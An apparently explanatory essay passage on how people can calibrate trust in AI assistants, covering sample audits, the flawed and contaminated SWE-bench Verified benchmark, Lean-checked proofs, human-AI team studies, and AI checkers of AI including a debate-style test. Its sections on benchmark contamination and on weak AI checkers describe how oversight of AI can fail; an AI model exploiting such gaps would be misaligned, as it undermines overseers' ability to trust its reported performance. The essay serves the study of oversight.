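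People can build a track record for an assistant by checking a sample of its answers. If the assistant is right with probability a, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all right is aⁿ. Someone who checks n such answers and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the assistant's accuracy is above the value of a for which aⁿ = 0.05, because an assistant with any lower accuracy would produce a perfect sample less than one time in twenty.

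| Answers checked, all of them right | Accuracy is above about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One error in 20 would lower the second figure from 86 to 78 per cent. Suppose the lawyer with 200 contracts reads 20 of them, chosen at random, and finds all 20 summaries correct. By the same standard, up to 26 of the 200 summaries could still be wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a wrong summary would harm her client.

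These figures apply only to questions from the same population as the sample. The lawyer can meet this condition because she can check any of the contracts and can choose them at random. The woman cannot check any line of her letter, so she would have to test the assistant on something else. Suppose it is right on 98 per cent of the questions she can check and 70 per cent of those she cannot. If she checks 20 answers, she has about a two in three chance of finding no errors. If she finds none, she might conclude that the assistant is right at least 86 per cent of the time, when it is wrong on 30 per cent of the questions she depends on it for.

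There are several reasons to expect such a difference. Questions with published answers are easy to check, but the model may have seen those answers in training. If the woman tests the assistant on a famous Hungarian novel that she owns in English, she may be testing how well it can reproduce a published translation. Developers also find it easier to train models on tasks that a program can mark. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that nobody could hire enough people to grade long proofs for training. People can also check answers mostly on subjects they know, but they ask for help with subjects they don't. The difference could go the other way if the woman tested the assistant on material harder than a family letter.

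A track record can also go out of date. The assistant that passed the lawyer's audit in March may run on a different model in June. Goldman accepts that proven experts lend some credibility to the people they train, and a new model from the same developer deserves some trust on similar grounds. But the new model could be better on average and still be worse at the lawyer's kind of contract, so she would need to audit a fresh sample.

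### Credentials that need checking

Few people have time to audit an assistant themselves, so most rely on tests that others have run. Goldman treats degrees and professional qualifications as a form of agreement among experts, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider essential. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, play a similar role for AI models.

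SWE-bench Verified was for a time the usual benchmark for AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of a problem and must change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. Three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had not consistently solved. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions because it required details missing from the problem description. One test required a function named get_annotation, a name that a programmer could only have guessed or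 seen in the original solution.

The 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3. But 82 problems are 16 per cent of the 500, and if none of them could be solved fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best model had already reached 80.9 per cent.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. Given hints, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced parts of the original solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from only a problem's identifying number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A user could not have told from a score how much bad tests had lowered it or memorised answers had raised it.

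An outside evaluator can help, especially when a developer has an interest in the result. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. But outside evaluators may need checking too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and that this became public only after OpenAI achieved a record score on it. The funding does not show that the score was wrong, but people who thought FrontierMath was independent lacked a fact they needed to judge it.

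Even a sound benchmark measures performance only on the kinds of questions it contains. A high score for repairing Python code is weak evidence that an AI can translate handwritten Hungarian, just as a surgeon's qualifications would be weak evidence that she can.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, someone can write a proof in a language called Lean, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If the proof passes, a reader can accept it without knowing how reliable or honest the author was.

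On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be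 right or repairable, but thought some of the proofs without a machine-checked Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Outsiders cannot easily use OpenAI's collection of 722 math manuscripts as a track record for the model that produced them, because a collection of successes does not show how often the model fails, or how often it produces a convincing proof that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

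A Lean check removes much of this uncertainty for an individual result. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, each with a formal proof. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the proofs contained "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a step they have not proved. When Lean accepts a proof with no such gaps, the conclusion follows from the assumptions and definitions in the file, unless the checker has a fault.

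But the Lean file may not state the claim that the manuscript makes in English. Lean would correctly accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes. Someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means anything interesting. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes the mathematician's remaining task as understanding the technical terms in the theorem. This is far less work than checking the proof, although in advanced mathematics even the terms may require a specialist. A Lean check also doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

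Formal proof has uses outside mathematics, but only for questions that people can state precisely. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, suggests proving that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) imposes a certain maximum liability, or that a set of security policies achieves its purpose under certain assumptions. If those assumptions are false, the policies may fail even though the proof is valid. For the letter, nobody could write a formal statement whose proof would show that the grandmother meant "sold".

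### Is calibrated trust still the right aim?

Users often lack good evidence of an AI's accuracy, but it still makes sense to ask that their trust match it. The main reason is that the AI has an error rate on each kind of question, which an institution may be able to measure even if the user cannot. An archive could test the assistant on 300 lines from similar letters with reliable translations. If the assistant got 255 right, the archive could tell visitors that it is right about 85 per cent of the time, give or take 4 points. The woman still could not check her own line, but she would have the kind of reason Hardwig describes for trusting the assistant to about that degree. Researchers also need calibration as a standard, because without it they could not say that people who follow a bad advisor trust it too much.

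Benk and Sokol accept calibrated trust as an aim for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which all the options and possible outcomes are known. They object that researchers also apply it to large-world problems, in which people may not know all their options, what could happen, or even what they want. Working out what the verb means is a small-world problem, but deciding what the family should do about the house may be a large-world one.

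One objection to calibrated trust is that it presupposes an oracle that can judge whether the AI's answers are correct, and most large-world decisions have none. The objection's example is a hiker in fog, who can know which path is shorter but not which one will avoid a head injury. However, measuring an AI's reliability requires known outcomes only for a sample of similar cases, not for the case at hand. A mountain rescue service could count injuries per thousand hikers on each path in wet weather and compare the AI's risk estimates with those figures. The objection holds when nobody can judge the answers even for a sample of cases, as with some questions of taste or value.

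They also argue that calibration needs a stable standard, whereas an AI may change its user's beliefs, preferences or goals, and so change what counts as good advice. This objection does not affect factual questions, because nothing the assistant tells the woman can change what her grandmother wrote. It is stronger when people ask for advice. Suppose a man asks whether to take a better-paid job abroad, and the assistant persuades him to care more about money. The advice to take the job may then be good by his new standard and bad by his old one. Researchers would have to choose between these standards on grounds other than calibration. If they used the old one, they would count every change of mind as a failure, including those he is glad of.

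A third assumption is that the decision is already defined, so the user only has to choose whether to trust the answer. Benk and Sokol point out that working out the options and what matters is often the hard part. The hiker could trust the tool's distances exactly as much as they deserve and still forget about shelter. Calibrated trust is therefore not enough for a good decision, but it can still be the right aim for the part of the decision it covers. A hiker whose trust varied properly with the task would believe the tool about distance without assuming that the shorter path was safer, but would still have to think of shelter or have a tool that reminded them.

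Benk and Sokol's broadest point is that relying on an AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty. They draw on Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who in 1999 described several strategies people use to make decisions easier, such as following a rule, taking small steps, or delegating to someone else. Calibration helps people judge whether an AI is trustworthy enough to make a decision for them, but the woman might do better to take a small step, such as paying a translator to look at one line.

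To choose between these strategies, though, she needs to know how far she can trust the assistant. Suppose the translator charges £30 and is always right, and acting on a wrong reading would cost the family £300. Paying the translator is worthwhile if the assistant has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The archive's figure for that chance is 15 per cent, so she should pay. If she thought the assistant was 95 per cent likely to be right, she would wrongly decide not to.

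Benk and Sokol would rather judge a decision by how people reached it than by how it turned out. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury. It is also hard to see how anyone could identify a good way of deciding without looking at results. If hikers who list their options before consulting the tool get hurt just as often as those who don't, and are no happier with their choices, there is little reason to recommend the list. A single injury is weak evidence of whether the hiker decided well, but the results of many such decisions would be good evidence.

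## Which changes to the task or the interface reduce misuse and disuse?

The designers of an assistant can change what the woman sees, when she sees it, and what she has to do before she accepts a translation, even though they cannot teach her Hungarian. Researchers have tested many such changes. This section starts with how well people do with AI advice without them.

### How people do with ordinary AI advice

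*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports the combined results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together. Because the tasks varied so much, differences are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

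Whether people and AI did better together depended largely on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. People alone classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent right, the AI 73, and the two together 69. The AI's help therefore raised people's accuracy on the reviews by 14 points, but copying its answer every time would have raised it by 18.

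Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the hotel reviews are the more worrying case, because people mostly consult an assistant about things they know little about. But it is harsh to compare the combined result with the better of the person or the AI alone, because someone who cannot check answers does not know which is better. Picking one of the two at random for the hotel reviews would average 64 per cent, less than the 69 per cent that people actually got.

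The two remedies researchers had studied most, explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, made no significant difference to the results.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations went with a larger improvement over people alone, but that could be simply because they persuade people to copy an AI that is better than they are.

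Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers for this update. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, and had a model from another company check further samples. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. The researchers acknowledge that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

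### Making the answer checkable

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They think this is why explanations so often fail, since most of those that researchers have tested describe how the AI reached its answer instead, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced it most.

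One example is a maze task in which a person has to say whether there is a way through, and an AI answers "yes" and draws its route. The person can trace the route to see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, they would have to solve the maze or trust the AI's answer. Finding a route can take a long search, but checking one only requires following it to the end.

Even here, a drawn route can only confirm the answer "yes". If the route crosses a wall, there may still be another way through, so a single route can't support the answer "no". Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. They conjecture that people would do well if the AI drew the shortest route to each exit. People could then compare the three lengths, but they would still have to trust the AI that no shorter routes exist.

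Checkable answers are useful even when the AI is usually wrong. Suppose a woman labels half of a set of images correctly on her own, and an AI labels one in ten correctly. If she can always tell when the AI's label is right, she can accept those labels and work out the rest herself, which would make her right 55 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, she would be right 95 per cent of the time. The better AI helps her more, but she doesn't need to trust either one because she can check their labels.

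A medical diagnosis is much harder to verify. Suppose an AI reads a lung scan, reports cancer and highlights the area that influenced its answer. If that area lies outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious, but the diagnosis may still be right, and the doctor has to read the scan from scratch. If the area is a shadow inside the lung, the highlight doesn't show whether the shadow is a tumour. A patient looking at the same picture might not even know where the lung ends. Whether an explanation makes an answer checkable therefore depends on both the explanation and the reader.

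Fok and Weld tested their idea against 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people check the answer in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together beat either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without the explanation. But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. A fairer test would have people classify the explanations without seeing the results.

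The assistant could make part of the Hungarian letter checkable in this way. "Eladta" means "sold" and "kiadta" can mean "rented out". If the assistant pointed to the word in the photograph and quoted a dictionary entry for each verb, the woman could check whether her grandmother had written "el" or "ki" at the start, even without knowing Hungarian. She still could not rule out an idiom or a joke, just as the person with the maze cannot rule out another route.

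*Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026) found that people look at evidence when they can. Non-experts judged claims, and an AI's verdicts on them, with the option of opening the underlying evidence. They used it in every condition of the experiment, regardless of how certain the AI was or whether it was right. When the AI also gave a written explanation, they opened the evidence less often, but they went back to it if the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. An explanation can therefore take the place of checking, as the scores for reasoning steps seemed to do in Villavicencio and colleagues' study. Participants also tried to work out how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had deliberately removed the sources' names. An interface that hides the source of a quotation therefore leaves out information people need to judge it.

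### Making people think first

Making an answer checkable helps only if people check it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely examine each piece of AI advice and instead decide whether to follow it based on their general view of how good the AI is. An explanation may then just make the AI look competent. To interrupt this habit, Buçinca and colleagues borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where doctors use checklists and planned pauses to avoid jumping to a diagnosis.

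They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained little. One group had no AI. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with an explanation, and one of these also saw its confidence when it was unsure. The other three groups had to do something first:

- One group saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
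- Another made a choice alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- The last waited 30 seconds, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

Taken together, the three forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two ordinary ones, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop those designs.

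People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the forcing designs than people who do not, although the second group may need the help more.

Participants also already knew something about the meals. Most people have some idea whether rice or chicken contains more carbohydrate, and a pause gives them time to use it. The woman could look at a page of Hungarian for 30 seconds and know no more than before. Her brother would gain more from having to write down his own reading first.

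A button that lets people choose whether to consult the AI is probably the weakest of these measures. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people who had that choice consulted the AI on about five questions out of six.

Forcing people to answer first may also increase disuse, as it perhaps did among He and colleagues' participants. How much this matters depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a new design cuts the share of wrong advice that people accept from 60 per cent to 30. They then accept six fewer wrong answers, though some of their own answers to those questions will be wrong too. If the design also makes them reject an extra 10 per cent of the right advice, they lose eight correct answers. As AI improves, a given rise in disuse loses people more correct answers and a given fall in misuse prevents fewer errors, so a design that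 helped with a mediocre AI in 2021 could do harm with a much better one.

### Showing people failures and limits

Another approach is to show people what the system gets wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 people operating a simulated plant. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid missing a fault, while the others only heard that it might fail.

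Those who had experienced misses monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, in which people overlook a fault because the aid is silent. But they had learned only about the kind of failure they had seen. They checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and made just as many commission errors, in which people act on a wrong recommendation.

Lee and See call this functional specificity. It is reasonable up to a point, because an aid that misses alarms may still diagnose well. But it also means that a demonstration protects people only against the kind of error it contains. If the woman caught the assistant skipping a line of the letter, she might start counting lines but still accept a wrong verb.

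According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, practice alone does not stop people from monitoring automation too little, and neither training nor instructions prevent them from deferring to faulty decision aids. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. The fall in omission errors suggests that this conclusion is slightly too pessimistic, but that result comes from only 24 people.

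Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried telling ordinary users about an AI's weaknesses. The 418 participants, a representative sample from the United Kingdom, each looked at 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its quality.

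Before the task, one group of participants saw no examples. Other groups saw an example where the AI was confident, an example where it was unsure, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. Only this disclosure reliably improved calibration, and it did so for ratings of individual cases but not for trust in the system as a whole.

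Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve as participants saw more cases, but it did not. Only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants were in much the same position as the students in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback.

The set of 15 cases people saw explained far more of the differences in calibration than what they had learned beforehand. This may be partly because the researchers measured calibration as the distance between a participant's trust and the AI's performance on the cases that participant saw. Suppose everyone's trust is 70, whichever cases they see. People for whom the AI is right in 65 per cent of cases will be 5 points out, and people for whom it is right in 90 per cent will be 20 points out, even though both groups trust the AI equally.

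A disclosure of an AI's limits takes only a minute or so of the user's time, but someone first has to find those limits by testing the AI on cases with known answers. A disclosure can also backfire, as happened when Dzindolet and colleagues explained an aid's errors.

### Fitting the support to the task

If an explanation works by making an answer checkable, it should work better on some tasks than on others. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel of a pattern, and on logic questions from the US law school admission test. In both comparisons, each person answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them.

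On the visual puzzles, 20 people without AI got 24.6 per cent right. Four other groups of 20 saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heat map of the image or the probability of each option. These groups got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent right, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. None did noticeably better than the 60 per cent it would have scored by copying the AI's answers.

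The logic questions gave a different result:

| What people saw besides the AI's answer | Accepted its answer when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

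The model's explanations reduced both disuse and misuse, which is rare. Fok and Weld's account suggests that this is because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of a written argument against the passage. A description of shapes in a puzzle may be harder to check against the picture. However, Fok and Weld had classed explanations of logic questions as impossible to check, so either they were wrong or the newer explanations were better.

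The better result on the logic questions may also be partly due to better explanations, since ChatGPT-5 wrote them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, wrote those for the puzzles. Each group had only 20 people. No group answered the logic questions without AI, so it is unclear how much of the 72.5 per cent people could have achieved alone. Even with the best support, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

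In an earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an explanation that did not help people check the AI's answer raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. The 27 participants first solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

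Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a program had divided the puzzles between person and AI. The program would have accepted the AI's answer when one option was clearly more probable than the next, and otherwise kept the person's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent. This estimate reuses one group's answers, so nobody has yet worked under this rule. Dividing questions between people and AI has, however, had a larger test elsewhere.

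### Using AI to check AI

A person who cannot check an answer might ask a second AI to help. Developers have the same problem, because they train and test models partly on human ratings, and raters increasingly find the answers hard to judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate.

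Researchers built an AI that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI's verdicts were right 87.7 per cent of the time. Paid online raters, who could also search the web, were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent when the researchers took the majority view on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, and the raters' majority was right 71.3 per cent. Giving people only these sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

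To test whether the AI could help people with those 280 sentences, the researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of its work. It was unclear whether the help would still be useful when the AI was less accurate than the people it was helping.

| What raters saw | Effect when the AI's verdict was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
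| Search results and selected quotations | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| Verdict only | Accuracy rose | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Accuracy rose to 86% | Accuracy fell |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people the AI's reasoning along with its verdict helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Only the search results with quotations significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, to 73.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues call this the one form of help that works when the AI is right and does no harm when it is wrong. But a bare verdict also did no statistically significant harm when the AI was wrong, so it differs less from the quotations than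 their description suggests.

The two opposing arguments are a simple version of "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other. They neither misled people nor helped them. Raters had about twice as much text to read as with any other form of help, and may have ignored it.

When more raters worked with the quotations, their majority view was right on 91.3 per cent of the full set, compared with 89.3 per cent when raters had no help. Practice may account for part of that gain, because the raters without help had worked earlier, while those with quotations included people from previous rounds. In a later round, practised raters without help were individually right 82.7 per cent of the time, and combining their majority view with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3 per cent. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the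 AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

So help that suits beginners may stop suiting them within a few rounds. It also takes a lot of rater time, because a rater took about four minutes per sentence with quotations, and a majority view needs several raters.

### Who checks the checker?

In these experiments, the researchers could see which help was good because they had an answer key. Users don't have one, so if the woman asks a second assistant whether the first translated the verb correctly, she has to decide how far to trust the second. Asking a third assistant about the second would leave her with the same problem.

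A poor checker can also be more reassuring than a good one. Suppose the first assistant gets 80 of 100 lines right. A good checker flags 14 of the 20 mistakes and wrongly flags 8 correct lines, so 72 of the 78 unflagged lines (92 per cent) are right. A checker that shares many of the first assistant's mistakes flags only 6 of the 20, along with the same 8 correct lines, so 72 of the 86 unflagged lines (84 per cent) are right. The woman sees 22 flags from the good checker and 14 from the poor one. If she takes fewer flags as a sign of a better translation, she will trust the assistant more when she has the poor checker.

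Adding more AI assistants to check the first one isn't enough, because each checker also needs checking. The user eventually needs something she can judge without asking another AI, or something whose reliability somebody has measured. If she is using AI to translate letters from an archive, she can compare the first few characters of a verb with a dictionary entry. The archive can also test the AI checker on letters with known translations and tell her how many errors it misses. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules, so its result doesn't depend on how convincing an argument seems.

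The quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment reduced how much raters had to trust the AI. The interface guaranteed that the quoted words came from the web page, but raters still had to decide whether the page was trustworthy, and they could not see evidence that the AI had missed or left out. They had to judge whether the AI's search was fair, which is easier than judging whether its conclusion was right but still required them to assess the AI.

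All of this depends on people using the chance to check. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, a system in which AI agents help researchers survey the published studies on a topic. The system drafts research questions, searches for papers, and writes summaries and a report. At several points, the researcher must approve its work before it can continue.

Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, used the system for about 15 minutes and then rated from 1 to 5 how far they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two (35 per cent) answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that roughly a third would accept the system's work without checking it.

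This was at most a stated intention. Nobody observed whether the 22 participants skipped any checks. Someone who feels trusting after 15 minutes might still read the sources before publishing a review under their name, while others who gave a low rating might click "approve" when a deadline came. The study did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so it cannot show that a rating of 4 was too high.

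The practical worry is still valid, because a person can pass each checkpoint with a single click. Islam and colleagues propose requiring more checking where a mistake would do the most damage, such as making researchers open a cited source or compare particular claims with it. This would combine Buçinca and colleagues' forced effort with Fok and Weld's checkable answers, so that people would spend the effort checking claims against sources. Nobody has tested this proposal in CoSLR yet.

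### What each remedy requires

Several of these remedies don't require the answer to the user's own question, but they do require known answers to similar ones. Someone must test the system on such cases before anyone can demonstrate its failures, disclose its limits, decide which questions to leave to it, correct people's self-confidence through practice, or establish that a displayed confidence of 80 per cent means the AI is right about 80 per cent of the time. Developers and institutions such as the archive are better placed to do this testing than individual users. The results go out of date when the model changes or, as with Jain and colleagues' raters, when the people change.

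Other remedies, such as answering first, pausing, tracing a route, following an argument and weighing a quotation, depend on knowledge the user already has, but the amount varies greatly. A doctor needs years of training to question a reading of a lung scan, while the woman needs only the alphabet to tell "eladta" from "kiadta". Designers can often do more by reducing the knowledge a check requires than by urging people to think harder.

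Very little helps users who have neither relevant knowledge nor a way to check the answer. An interface can make them wait 30 seconds or click to confirm, but there is no reason to expect this to improve their judgement if they have nothing to consider. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, or that a proof follows from its assumptions, and users need no special knowledge to accept that result. But this doesn't establish whether the source is right or the assumptions are true. Where no such check exists, the woman can still limit the damage from a wrong translation, for example by asking the cousin's family what they remember about the house before she mentions a sale.
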